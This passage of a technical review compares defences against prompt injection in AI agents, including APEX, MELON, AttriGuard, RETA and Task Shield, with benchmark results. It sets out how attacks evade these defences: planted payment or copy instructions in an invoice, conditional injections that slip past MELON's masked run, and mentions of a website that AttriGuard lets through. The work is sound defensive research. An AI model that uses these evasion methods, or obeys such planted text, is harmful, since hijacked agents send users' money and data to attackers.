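| Without repair and replanning | 0% | 1.1% | 3.9% |

These figures are attack success rates. On Agent Security Bench, the attacks try to make the agent call an extra tool supplied by the attacker. WRAP rejects such calls because the contract doesn't include the tool. PLANT usually has nothing useful to mark in these cases, so removing WRAP leaves the agent almost undefended. On the other two benchmarks, some attacks are hidden inside actions that look legitimate, and each component catches cases the other misses. Repair and replanning mainly protect utility. Without them, utility under attack on MCPTox fell from 75.5% to 48.2%.

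WRAP rejected a legitimate action in 218 of the 5,486 attacked cases, including 74 of the 629 on AgentDojo, where arguments often depend on several earlier results. Mistakes in the contract itself affected only 34 cases.

### The assumptions behind APEX's proof

*APEX* includes a proof that the defence allows only actions the user authorised. The proof assumes that the contract permits only what the user authorised, that the receipts are accurate, and that the language model chooses correctly wherever a clause leaves it a choice. It also assumes that APEX checks every action that affects the outside world before it happens.

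An attacker can't influence the contract, but could influence the model's later choices, because the model makes them while reading text the attacker may have written. If planted text in the rent notice stated a second, larger increase, the model would have two candidates, and the proof assumes that it picks the right one. The proof is still useful because it narrows the places where an attack on WRAP could succeed to a few judgements that a developer can test.

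The last assumption depends on how APEX identifies tools that affect the outside world. For MCP servers, it uses the tool's name, and treats a tool as having outside effects unless the name marks it as a read-only lookup. A tool that sent data out but was named as a lookup would not be checked.

PLANT's separate guarantee holds only if markers cover every route the attacker's value could take to the action. APEX often can't place markers on all of these routes without disturbing the user's task.

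### Why a contract can't contain a delegated task

The invoice contract can leave Dana's address unspecified because the user's request already determines the action, the argument and the source. The request "do the items on my to-do list" determines only the source, so there is no action to put in an Effect clause.

A planner could try to allow for everything, as Garby and colleagues saw CaMeL do in an AgentDojo task where the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a program that went through the instructions one by one, with a branch for every tool. CaMeL's guarantee still held, since the file's contents could only determine which of the program's existing branches ran. But whoever wrote the file could use those branches to call any tool, and two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

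Policies on the arguments would stop such attacks, but they would also stop the legitimate instructions, which come from the same file. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, can avoid this by endorsing a particular use of untrusted data, such as paying the account that a file specifies. It does this when it writes its program, before reading anything untrusted. With two of their models, removing this ability lowered the share of completed banking tasks from 75% to 62.5% and from 64.6% to 54.2%.

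With endorsement, Randori let attacks succeed in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The CaMeL paper reports a successful attack of the same kind and places it outside its threat model. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but also couldn't make the payment the user wanted.

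## Testing whether an action depends on the user's request

Two more defences, MELON and AttriGuard, change part of what the agent reads, ask for its next action again and compare the two actions. If the agent would make the same tool call with the user's request hidden, the call probably came from an instruction in the content it read. Neither defence needs a list of permitted actions or a record of where each value came from.

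### MELON's masked run

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from a difference between honest and hijacked agents. An honest agent's next action depends on the user task T, its own earlier actions A and the tool outputs O. Once planted text has taken over, the outputs alone largely determine the action:

P(next action | T, A, O) ≈ P(next action | O)

In an honest run, the left side is much larger than the right.

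To test for this, MELON queries the model a second time at each step, before the agent's proposed calls take effect. This masked run receives all the tool outputs so far, but not the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. In place of the request, it has a neutral prompt to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. A safe agent should never follow such instructions, but MELON doesn't execute the masked run's calls and uses them only to identify which calls the content can produce by itself. Zhu and colleagues also tried deleting the request without replacing it, but the model then tended to imitate the earlier tool outputs and make arbitrary calls.

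MELON stores the masked run's calls in a cache, because the two runs may reach a planted instruction at different times. The real agent might do the user's work first, while the masked run has nothing else to do. MELON then converts each call into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and raises an alert if

sim(c, h) > θ

for any call c that the real agent proposes and any call h in the cache. Here sim measures how similar two embeddings are, and θ is 0.8. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, so two differently worded messages to the same address still match. An alert ends the whole run.

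Once the agent has read the invoice, the two runs should go roughly as follows:

| Planted text | Real run | Masked run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Emails Dana | No calls | Email goes out |
| Added payment | Emails Dana, pays the attacker | Pays the attacker | MELON ends the run before the payment |
| Copy to a stranger, as a separate email | Emails Dana, emails the stranger | Emails the stranger | MELON ends the run before the second email |
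| Copy to a stranger, within Dana's email | Emails Dana with the stranger in copy | Emails the stranger | Uncertain, because MELON ignores the copy field |
| False total | Emails Dana | No calls | Email goes out with the wrong total |

A legitimate invoice may also include a request for payment, which could lead the agent to propose a payment in the masked run. This causes no false alarm here, because the user asked only for a summary and the agent proposes no matching payment in the real run. But if the user had asked the agent to pay the invoice, it would propose the payment in both runs and MELON would block it.

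On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON wrongly stopped 9 of the 97 user tasks. In each one, the user had told the agent to act on outside content, for example by paying a bill or doing a to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alerts identify real risks, since nobody had verified the instructions. That is fair for an open-ended list, but a user who asks an agent to pay a particular bill will reasonably see a blocked payment as a failure.

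### MELON's results and the word "provable"

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four static attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%, while utility without an attack fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. Against the most effective of the four attacks, the success rate fell from 51.0% to 1.0%, but utility under attack fell from 54.1% to 32.9% because an alert ends the user's task along with the attacker's. A version that also repeats the user's request after each tool output averaged 68.7% utility under attack, close to the undefended agent's 69.1%, with an attack success rate of 0.3%.

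Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON across three models. In 73% of them, the attacker's goal needed only a text reply, such as one persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to match. In another 15%, the real run reused information the agent already had while the masked run fetched it again, so their tool calls differed. In the rest, the agent invented either a piece of information or a tool.

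The word "provable" in the full title of *MELON* refers to an extension that averages the similarity scores from n different neutral prompts. Let μ be the expected score when there is an attack. If μ is above the threshold θ, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, gives

P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

A matching bound applies to false alarms. With 100 prompts, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound on the chance of a miss is about 3.4 in 10,000 (the paper gives 1.8, apparently because of an arithmetic slip). The main experiments used only one prompt, for which the same values give a bound of 92%, which guarantees almost no protection.

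Adding prompts reduces random error, but the proof assumes that attacks score above the threshold on average, and an attacker will try to make that false. The scores are also unlikely to be independent, since they all come from one model processing the same text. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that MELON stops attacks designed to evade it.

### Instructions that wait for a particular request

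An attacker can break that assumption with a conditional instruction, which applies only if the user makes a particular request. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice containing an instruction that takes effect only if the user asks the agent to pay the invoice.

Suppose the planted instruction in Dana's case is to send the stranger a copy only if the user wants the summary emailed to someone. In the real run, the user does want that, so a hijacked agent emails both Dana and the stranger. In the masked run, the neutral prompt doesn't mention email, so the condition isn't met and the model makes no call, even though it is following the planted instruction. The cache stays empty, so both emails go out.

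The attacker's call now depends on the user's request, just as a legitimate call does, so MELON's test can't distinguish the two. More neutral prompts would help only if one happened to meet the condition.

Attackers can find this gap without knowing how MELON works. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search reached a 76% success rate against MELON by finding attacks that triggered the harmful call only in the real run.

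Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases so that each attack was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action or answer. The original versions had all failed, even without a defence. The new ones succeeded in 7 cases without a defence and 8 with MELON. MELON gave no measurable protection, but all three properties changed together, so it's unclear how much of that was due to making the attacks conditional.

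Conditional wording can also make the agent itself more likely to follow planted instructions. In tests reported in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Grok-4.20 never carried out an attacker's goals when the planted text stated them as direct commands, but did so 34.2% of the time when the same goals were conditional on something that came up later.

### AttriGuard's weakened text

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request in the second run and changes the tool outputs instead. It rewrites the outputs to keep the facts but weaken the commands, then checks whether the agent still makes the call. A condition about the user's request would still be met in this run, so an attacker can't evade detection simply by making an injected instruction depend on that request.

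The quantity they would like to measure is the control effect of the tool outputs on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes c after reading the original outputs. p₀(c) is the probability after reading an ideal version that has the same information but no power to steer the agent. A large control effect means that the content is driving the call. Nobody can produce the ideal version, and commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the test in three stages:

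1. **Rewriting.** A language model turns structured data into plain prose, and then turns anything addressed to the reader into a report of what the text says. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens the reasons the text gives for acting.
2. **Replay.** The agent chooses its next action again, with the original request, its actual earlier actions and the rewritten outputs. Keeping the earlier actions fixed stops the two runs from drifting apart for unrelated reasons.
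3. **Comparison.** If the replay doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the arguments match exactly, the call runs. If only the arguments differ, a language model sees the user's task and both versions, and judges whether the call is consistent with the task.

After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, and continues working.

In the added-payment case, the rewritten invoice would merely report that the text contains a payment request. In the replay, the agent should email Dana and pay nobody, so AttriGuard would block the payment. If the agent originally copies the stranger into Dana's email, the replay would probably produce an email to Dana alone. The judge could then see the extra recipient by comparing the two emails, whereas Task Shield has to notice it in a single call. But a polite note about a records address contains little commanding language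 to weaken. If the agent copies in the stranger during the replay too, the comparison won't reveal the problem.

He, Zhu and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four static attacks, and it cut the attack success rate to zero or near zero in every case. They excluded attacks that need only text, such as the false total, and tasks that leave a decision entirely to outside content. With Llama 3.3 70B, benign utility fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. Most of the drop was in the travel suite, where tasks can take up to 18 tool calls and each call can raise a false alarm.

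They also tried having the agent work directly from the rewritten text, without a second run. This stopped the attacks in their test too, but benign utility was 61.8%, compared with 70.6% for the full system, because rewriting can lose details that the task needs.

The adaptive test used 61 cases, with up to 200 attempts at each. Attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in four cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and six with Llama. They succeeded against MELON, which was tested only with Gemini, in 50. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes against AttriGuard. Every successful attack had the same goal of making the agent visit a particular website. The attacker could avoid commands and just mention that the site had more information, and the agent then visited it as a reasonable step in the user's task. AttriGuard is therefore weakest when the attacker's goal looks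 like part of that task.

### Influence and authority

Both defences treat certain kinds of influence from outside content as a sign of attack, but legitimate actions also depend on outside content. Influencing an action is different from having authority over it, which means being entitled to decide it. In the earlier example of a payment to Alice, the record with her account number influences the payment but has no authority over it.

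*Influence Is Not Authority* presents this as an objection to the whole family of defences. Its main experiment uses a score modelled on *CausalArmor* (2026), which estimates how much each source supports a call by removing the sources one at a time. A call looks more like an attack when untrusted content supports it more and the user's request supports it less. In the matched cases described earlier, the harmless change of source shifted this score about twice as much, on average, as the difference between an authorised and an unauthorised call did.

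This is strong evidence against using a simple threshold on such a score. A threshold that flagged no authorised calls caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised calls with one scoring model and 18 of 48 with another. Stricter thresholds caught more, but they also flagged authorised calls.

The same result doesn't directly apply to MELON, because a bank record with Alice's account number contains no instruction to pay her. The masked run should therefore make no payment, and MELON should raise no alert. The confusion between influence and authority affects MELON in a narrower set of cases, where the content asks for the same action as the user, as in the bill payments it blocked.

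AttriGuard is also meant to allow for needed values, because its rewriting keeps them. The study tested it on matched calls alongside text that conflicted with the user's request. It blocked 47% of the authorised calls and 36% of the unauthorised ones, with too much uncertainty to say which it blocks more often. The problem arose before the judge saw the calls, because 138 of the 240 unauthorised calls exactly matched the replay and so ran automatically, compared with 70 of the 240 authorised calls. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones. The judge, which compares a call with the user's task, therefore separated the two better than the replay check did, but it still rejected far too many authorised calls.

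AttriGuard did better in complete runs. On 14 tasks with conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and in 2 of 70 with it. AttriGuard reduced authorised outcomes more when the text agreed with the request than when it conflicted, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorised one. The conflicting text was the same throughout, so these runs don't show how AttriGuard would handle an attacker who adapts.

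The objection therefore rules out a simple threshold, but not every test that compares two runs. It also shows that such a test can't establish authorisation by itself. A developer could use the test to find suspicious calls and then check the recipient or account against what the user authorised.

The follow-up check also has to cover every call. In the version of AttriGuard that the study tested, blocking a call could make the software skip the check on the agent's next calls. This affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls, two of which produced the unauthorised outcome. The researchers fixed the fault with a local patch.

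## Training the agent to check its own actions

Task Shield uses a language model to check each message, and MELON queries the agent's model twice at every step. A developer who controls the agent's own model can instead train that model to compare its actions with the user's task. The agent then needs no second model at run time. It can also ignore an instruction planted in the invoice and still email Dana, whereas MELON ends the run.

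Meta SecAlign, a well-known earlier example of training a model to resist injections, was trained on pairs of responses to poisoned text, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the attacker. The training makes the first kind more likely. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a 27-billion-parameter model and tested it on text tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded in 28.9% of cases, but an attacker trained against the defended model succeeded in 94.0%.

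He et al. blame such failures on models learning to recognise the attacks they saw in training. Their own method, RETA (June 2026), trains the agent to reason about the user's task before it acts.

### Two conditions on the agent's reasoning

After each tool result, an agent trained with RETA writes some reasoning and then makes its next tool calls. The reasoning should meet two conditions:

1. It explicitly identifies anything in the latest result that tries to redirect the agent away from the user's task.
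2. It justifies the next calls from the user's task alone, independently of any instructions in the tool results.

If the invoice contains an instruction to pay the attacker, the agent should point out the instruction, say that the user wants a summary sent to Dana, and send only that email. The second condition matters most for the polite note about a records address, which the agent might not recognise as an attack. The false total can pass both conditions because it isn't an instruction and the user asked for the email.

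In a pilot study, He and colleagues tested whether reasoning improves on ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good behaviour. They used Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo:

| Training | Benign utility | Attack success, unseen static attacks | Attack success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 54.6% | 4.19% | 27.5% |

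Adding reasoning made the model much better at resisting static attacks of kinds it hadn't trained on. The improvement against adaptive attacks is less certain because it was measured on only 40 cases, where successful attacks fell from 16 to 11. Fine-tuning reduced benign utility, and reasoning recovered less than half of the loss.

### A simulated attacker rewarded for variety

Some of the training attacks in the pilot came from a language model that learned to attack Qwen3-4B by trial and error. It settled on two successful templates and kept producing variations of them. The fine-tuned agent learned to resist those templates, but the success rate of one unseen kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

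RETA rewards its simulated attacker for variety as well as success. The attacker receives a malicious goal and the agent's current context, and writes text to plant in a tool result. An undefended copy of the agent then continues with the planted text in its context. If the copy carries out the malicious goal, the attacker earns a reward and the text goes into the training set for the defended agent.

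Counting different wordings would be a poor measure of variety, because the attacker could reword one trick indefinitely. Instead, a language model describes how each text gets its instruction across, for example by pretending that the current task is finished or by posing as an entry in the agent's own task list. A method called dictionary learning condenses these descriptions into 32 recurring elements. For each new text, a judge model looks at the most relevant elements and scores how fully they explain the trick. The score, e, runs from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (completely), and the diversity reward is

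r = 1 − (e − 1)/4

The attacker earns up to 1 for a new trick and 0 for a familiar one. Every 50 training steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary to include successful tricks that scored 1 or 2, so the attacker earns less for repeating them.

There is little direct evidence that the diversity reward helps. He and colleagues trained agents on attacks from successive phases of the attacker's training and tested them on one kind of attack they had not seen. The attack success rate fell from 50% to 20% over five phases with the reward, and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The trends differ, but the rates started 30 percentage points apart and ended only 5 points apart.

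The evidence for the simulated attacker as a whole is better. An adaptive attack succeeded in 20 of 40 cases against an agent trained only on static attacks, and in 7 of 40 against one trained on the simulated attacker's texts. Adding the reasoning and the full set of rewards reduced this to 3 of 40.

### Rewarding security, utility and reasoning together

The agent first learns from 2,000 examples how to write its reasoning. To make them, the team took runs in which the undefended agent had completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The undefended model then rewrote each run so that the agent completed only the user's task and gave reasoning that met the two conditions.

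Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts attacked tasks and the training favours whatever earned the highest rewards. Each completed run gets three scores:

- **Security** is 1 if the attacker's goal was not achieved, and 0 otherwise.
- **Utility** is 1 if the user's task was completed, and 0 otherwise.
- **Reasoning** is the share of the two conditions that the agent's reasoning met, averaged over its steps. A judge model decides this, but only during training.

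The algorithm compares each score with the scores of other runs in the same group. Writing A for how far a run is above or below its group's average, in standardised units, the combined signal before a final rescaling is

A = A(security) + A(utility) + 0.5 × A(reasoning)

An agent that stops as soon as it sees something suspicious scores 1 for security but 0 for utility. An agent that correctly describes the attack but then carries it out scores 0 for security, and good reasoning can't make up for that because it has half the weight of security.

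### RETA's results

He and colleagues trained two models on 560 attacked cases from AgentDyn and tested them on AgentDojo:

| Measure | Qwen3-4B, undefended | Qwen3-4B, RETA | Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | Llama 3.1 8B, RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, adaptive | 32.1% | 2.92% | 14.2% | 3.75% |
| Utility under attack, adaptive | 57.5% | 55.8% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| Attack success, static | 33.3% | 2.90% | 13.5% | 1.76% |
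| Utility under attack, static | 44.5% | 59.2% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| Benign utility | 61.9% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 45.4% |

The adaptive figures average six attacks on the 40 vulnerable cases that the team also used to test earlier defences. The attacks succeeded in 7 of 240 attempts for Qwen and 9 of 240 for Llama. Using vulnerable cases makes the test harder than a random sample would, but 40 is a small set. Five of the six attacks also relied on attacking models with only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker might well do better. The static figures are more precise because they average five kinds of attack, each on 420 cases.

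Meta SecAlign had higher adaptive attack success rates than RETA in the same tests (12.5% on Qwen and 5.0% on Llama), but on Qwen it also completed more user tasks under those attacks (69.2%). On Llama, the two defences differed by only three successful attacks.

RETA does not need a second model, but writing the reasoning takes time. On clean tasks, an agent trained with RETA took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long as the undefended agent, depending on the suite and the model.

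Both target models are small, and even without a defence they completed only about half to three fifths of the clean tasks. Training against injections can also help larger models. Guo and colleagues report that instruction-hierarchy training brought GPT-5-Mini to near the maximum score on an internal test of static attacks on agents. But that training doesn't include RETA's two conditions, so it's unclear how much RETA would add to a large model that already resists most attacks.

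### ReasAlign

Li, Yang and colleagues published a simpler version of the idea, *ReasAlign*, in January 2026. They took reading-comprehension questions and planted an instruction in each passage. They then told GPT-4o-mini where the instruction was and what the right answer was, and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. The reasoning consists of analysing the problem, working through the passage while identifying any conflicting instruction, and answering the user. They made some of the planted instructions harmless so that the trained model wouldn't learn to resist only harmful ones.

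ReasAlign fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on these examples. By default, it also uses a second model at run time, a separately trained judge. The main model writes three candidates for each step of its reasoning, and the judge picks the best.

Most of the benefit comes from the reasoning rather than the judge. On SEP, a benchmark of text tasks with planted instructions, the attack success rate was 66.9% for a model trained on the same data without reasoning. It was 4.6% with reasoning and one candidate per step, and 1.1% with reasoning and three candidates. A developer could therefore drop the judge and keep most of the protection, at least against static attacks.

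On CyberSecEval2, where the outside text often contains instructions the user wants followed, ReasAlign completed 94.6% of the user tasks with an attack success rate of 3.6%. Meta SecAlign completed 56.4% of the user tasks.

ReasAlign's evidence for agents is weaker. With Qwen2.5-14B on AgentDojo, ReasAlign cut the attack success rate from 14.5% to 2.4%, while benign utility fell from 27.4% to 24.9%. The attacks were static, and the agent failed most of its tasks even without an attack. RETA's evidence for agents is stronger because it includes adaptive attacks on agents that completed more of their tasks.

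### When the next call doesn't follow from the request

RETA's second condition has the same problem as the definitions of task alignment when the user's task is "do the items on my to-do list". Depending on how you read it, the condition either forbids paying the electricity bill or allows both that payment and the transfer that an attacker added to the list.

Less extreme versions of this problem are common. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies 12 of AgentDyn's 60 user tasks as leaving the action open, 30 as leaving open only its details, and 18 as fully specified.

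The second half of the condition is more lenient because it rules out relying on instructions in the tool results but not on information in them. But the trained agents don't always make this distinction. When He and colleagues inspected failed user tasks, they found agents that treated necessary data as unsafe, left out required details or stopped early. Some did so even without an attack.

RETA's training does discourage the agent from ignoring all third-party instructions. According to *AgentDyn*, each of its tasks requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, so an agent that ignored them all would receive no utility reward. But the main test was on AgentDojo, where few tasks depend on such instructions, so the results provide little evidence of how well RETA handles tasks that do.

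The ReasAlign paper gives an example of a delegated task, in which the user asks the agent to complete the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for an outreach message based on a résumé and adds that the message should admit to being written by an AI. The test treats this second instruction as the planted one. Meta SecAlign replied that the email contained no tasks, while ReasAlign wrote the message without the admission, as intended. However, nothing in the user's request distinguishes the two instructions, and Alice might have wanted both.

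Trained defences don't have to make agents ignore this much useful guidance. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe in *RAISED* how an agent with an earlier trained defence stopped partway through a password change to ask the user for a verification code, even though it could have retrieved the code itself and had been told to finish without help. They suggest that training had consistently discouraged the agent from following planted instructions but had given it little reason to follow legitimate ones from the same source.

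Their method has the model write its own practice tasks, many of which require following guidance in a tool result, and solve them without an attack. They then plant instructions in the tool results and train the model to respond as it did without them. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on AgentDyn, this cut the success rate of static attacks from 53.4% to 1.6%, while benign utility fell from 61.7% to 60.0%. Meta SecAlign's training method reduced benign utility to 45.6%.

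This training still doesn't solve the to-do list case. During training, Dhouib and colleagues know which text they planted, so they can show the model what it should have done without that text. The model that writes the practice attacks also isn't given the user's request, so it can't tailor an attack to look like one of the user's own to-do items.

### Whether the reasoning controls the action

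An agent can write a correct check of an action and then ignore it. In some of the attacks that still succeeded against RETA, the agent stated that the attacker's goal was untrusted and then called the tool that achieved it. He et al. think this persists after training because the security reward depends on the outcome of the whole run, and the agent gets no direct reward for acting on its reasoning at each step. They suggest adding one.

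*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports the same problem with a different defence, which inserts a warning into the agent's reasoning when it detects an injection. The researchers examined 108 runs that ended unsafely despite the warning. A recurring pattern was for the agent to correctly separate the user's task from the planted one and then make a tool call that ignored the distinction. They describe the reasoning as "advisory rather than binding".

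Written reasoning can also omit what influenced the model. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a study in which models used the hints they were given but mentioned them in fewer than 20% of cases. A sensible justification for copying an address into an email therefore does not prove that the agent chose the address for that reason. The RETA pilot shows that training with reasoning makes agents safer, but it does not show that the reasoning determines each call.

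An agent can also resist an attack without identifying it. SecOPD trains a model to respond to poisoned text as if the planted instruction weren't there, so its reasoning doesn't mention the injection, the opposite of RETA's first condition. With ten tries at each case, a trained attacker succeeded against SecOPD in 9.0% of cases, while the same kind of attacker succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 94.0%. On AgentDojo, SecOPD cut the success rate of a static attack from 26.7% to 4.7%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that silence about the injection may hinder monitors that look for signs of attack in the agent's reasoning. Such monitors can use RETA's explicit reasoning.

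With either method, the same model reads the attacker's text and chooses the tool call. Training can therefore make a bad call less likely, but it can't block the call the way separate software enforcing a rule can.

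## Measuring how well a task check works and what it costs

Several teams have tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, with widely different results. Counting only the most effective attack in each test, between 0.3% and 20% of attempts got past it, and its effect on ordinary work ranged from a small gain to the loss of half the tasks. A published figure therefore means little without the test conditions, and a developer who wants to know how well a check will work on their own agent has to test it on that agent.

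### Three tests of Task Shield

Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o as both agent and checker, and ran each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases once. Against the strongest of three static attacks, Task Shield cut the attack success rate from 47.69% to 2.07% (from 300 cases to 13). Nine of the 13 successful attacks were in the banking suite. Utility under attack rose from 50.08% to 69.79%.

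Benign utility was 73.20% with Task Shield and 69.07% without it. This is a difference of four tasks.

The four extra tasks completed with Task Shield are weak evidence that it helps with ordinary work. Jia and colleagues ran the defended agent themselves but took the undefended figures from AgentDojo's published data. The MELON paper gives 80.4% for an undefended GPT-4o agent on the same 97 tasks, so the two GPT-4o baselines differ by more than the apparent gain. With GPT-4o-mini, benign utility was 68.04% with or without Task Shield.

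*Will the User Ever Know?*, an August 2026 study of attacks that stay hidden from the user, tested Task Shield with four agents. The study's strongest attack succeeded in 4.00% to 20.23% of cases, depending on the agent's model. In October 2026, *APEX* reran Task Shield and seven other defences using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two of the 629 attacks got past Task Shield, but the agent completed only 42 of the 97 attack-free tasks, compared with 86 without a defence.

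| Study | Agent's model | Attacked cases | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Task Shield | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4o | 629 | 47.69% | 2.07% | 69.07% | 73.20% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 629 | 27.19% | 2.23% | 68.04% | 68.04% |
| *Will the User Ever Know?* | GPT-4o-mini | 949 | 38.46% | 4.00% | 70.10% | – |
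| *Will the User Ever Know?* | Llama 3.3 70B | 949 | 32.46% | 5.16% | 50.52% | – |
| *Will the User Ever Know?* | Qwen3-235B | 949 | 55.43% | 11.17% | 89.69% | – |
| *Will the User Ever Know?* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 949 | 47.84% | 20.23% | 73.20% | – |
| *APEX* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 629 | 17.01% | 0.32% | 88.66% | 43.30% |

### What might explain the differences

Task Shield's effectiveness clearly depends on the model. *Will the User Ever Know?* also tests it against the attack that Jia and colleagues used. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 2.21% of the time, almost the same as the 2.23% in the original paper. On the same benchmark and with the same code, it succeeded 0.11% of the time with Llama and 12.33% with Gemini. These figures don't show whether the difference came from the agent or the checker.

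The results also depend on which attack is used. Replacing the older attack with the new one raised the attack success rate against Task Shield from 2.21% to 4.00% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 12.33% to 20.23% with Gemini.

The version of the benchmark affects the averages. The 949 cases come from a newer AgentDojo with 560 workspace cases instead of 240, and attacks succeed less often in that suite. On the undefended Qwen agent, the new attack succeeded in 32.5% of workspace cases and in 82% to 96% of cases elsewhere, for an average of 55%. If the workspace rate stayed the same, the older mix of cases would give

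(128 + 101 + 115 + 78) / 629 = 67%

where the four numbers are successes in banking, Slack, travel and workspace. The average moves by 12 percentage points even though the agent and the attack haven't changed.

None of this explains why Task Shield halved benign utility in the APEX rerun, but the implementation might. Task Shield has no public code, so APEX's developers rebuilt it from the paper. They describe scoring each instruction and call, and rejecting a call when all its scores are zero, but they don't mention sending feedback so that the agent can try again. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, retrying kept frequent false alarms from reducing the number of completed tasks.

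DeepSeek-V4-Flash may also be a stricter judge than GPT-4o. A checker that gives too many zeros would stop nearly all attacks but leave a lot of work unfinished, as happened here. Results for AgentDojo's tool filter offer some support for this explanation. The filter completed 72.16% of clean tasks with GPT-4o in Jia and colleagues' tests but only 21.65% in the rerun with DeepSeek, which suggests that DeepSeek is too restrictive when deciding what a task needs.

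The model and the code changed together, so the published results don't show the effect of each change. Running the rebuilt version with GPT-4o, with and without feedback, would separate the two effects.

### Comparing types of defence

The APEX rerun is still useful for comparing defences because it tested them all on the same model and cases. They include Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and AgentShield, which plants decoys that an agent has no reason to touch unless it has been hijacked.

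| Defence | What it relies on | Benign utility, AgentDojo | Utility under attack, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.66% | 73.77% | 17.01% | 59.80% |
| Spotlighting | Marking untrusted text | 94.85% | 86.96% | 0.16% | 51.13% |
| Tool filter | A list of permitted tools | 21.65% | 22.42% | 0.16% | 15.29% |
| Task Shield | A model's judgement of each step | 43.30% | 49.76% | 0.32% | 14.51% |
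| MELON | A second run without the user's request | 51.55% | 38.95% | 0.64% | 13.48% |
| DRIFT | A plan that can change | 76.29% | 61.05% | 1.91% | 9.80% |
| Progent | Rules on arguments | 87.63% | 77.74% | 0.64% | 14.26% |
| CaMeL | A fixed program and source labels | 76.29% | 74.88% | 1.11% | 13.77% |
| AgentShield | Decoys | 83.51% | 79.81% | 0.48% | 42.50% |
| APEX | A contract and marker values | 86.60% | 80.29% | 0% | 0% |

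In the AgentDojo rerun, every defence let through at most 12 of 629 attacks, so their attack success rates barely differ. Even Spotlighting, which only marks text, let through one. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a similar defence only cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 47.69% to 41.65%. The near-zero rates in the rerun are therefore due as much to a newer model facing an old attack as to the defences.

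The differences between the defences are clearer on Agent Security Bench, where attacks add the attacker's own tools. Spotlighting let through half of these attacks, while the defences that restrict or check actions let through 15% or fewer, which supports judging the action instead of the text. Task Shield let through 14.51%, far more than the 0.3% that Ji and colleagues found on the same benchmark, so its results disagree here too.

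On AgentDojo, the defences differ much more in utility than in security. With Progent's rules on tool arguments, the agent completed one fewer of the 97 clean tasks, while with the tool filter it completed 65 fewer. A developer who looked only at attack success would rate the tool filter slightly above Progent.

APEX's developers were also testing their own system against its rivals, and some of their choices put the rivals at a disadvantage. They counted every request for the user's approval as a refusal, which penalises a defence like DRIFT that asks when it is unsure. They set MELON's similarity threshold to 0.1, the default in its released code, but the MELON paper gives 0.8. A lower threshold makes more pairs of calls count as matching, which could explain some of MELON's lost utility. They also had to write CaMeL's policy for Agent Security Bench themselves.

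Not all of the choices made in the rerun put the rival defences at a disadvantage. CaMeL completed 76.29% of clean tasks in the rerun, compared with 29% to 31% in tests by PACT's developers. The comparisons among the older defences are probably more reliable than the measured gap between them and APEX.

Task Shield did worst on attacks that combine steps that each look harmless alone. In SCR-Bench's attacks, one skill's output steers what another skill does, and Task Shield only reduced the attack success rate from 86.21% to 68.97%.

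### Static tests and adaptive attackers

All the results given so far come from static attacks. When He and colleagues switched from static to adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across seven earlier defences, including Spotlighting, two filters, MELON and Meta SecAlign, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%.

The static results were also a poor guide to which defence to choose. MELON, Meta SecAlign and a filter called PIGuard had low attack success rates in static tests, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded in up to 50% of cases. He et al. attribute this to the defences judging text that the attacker can reword.

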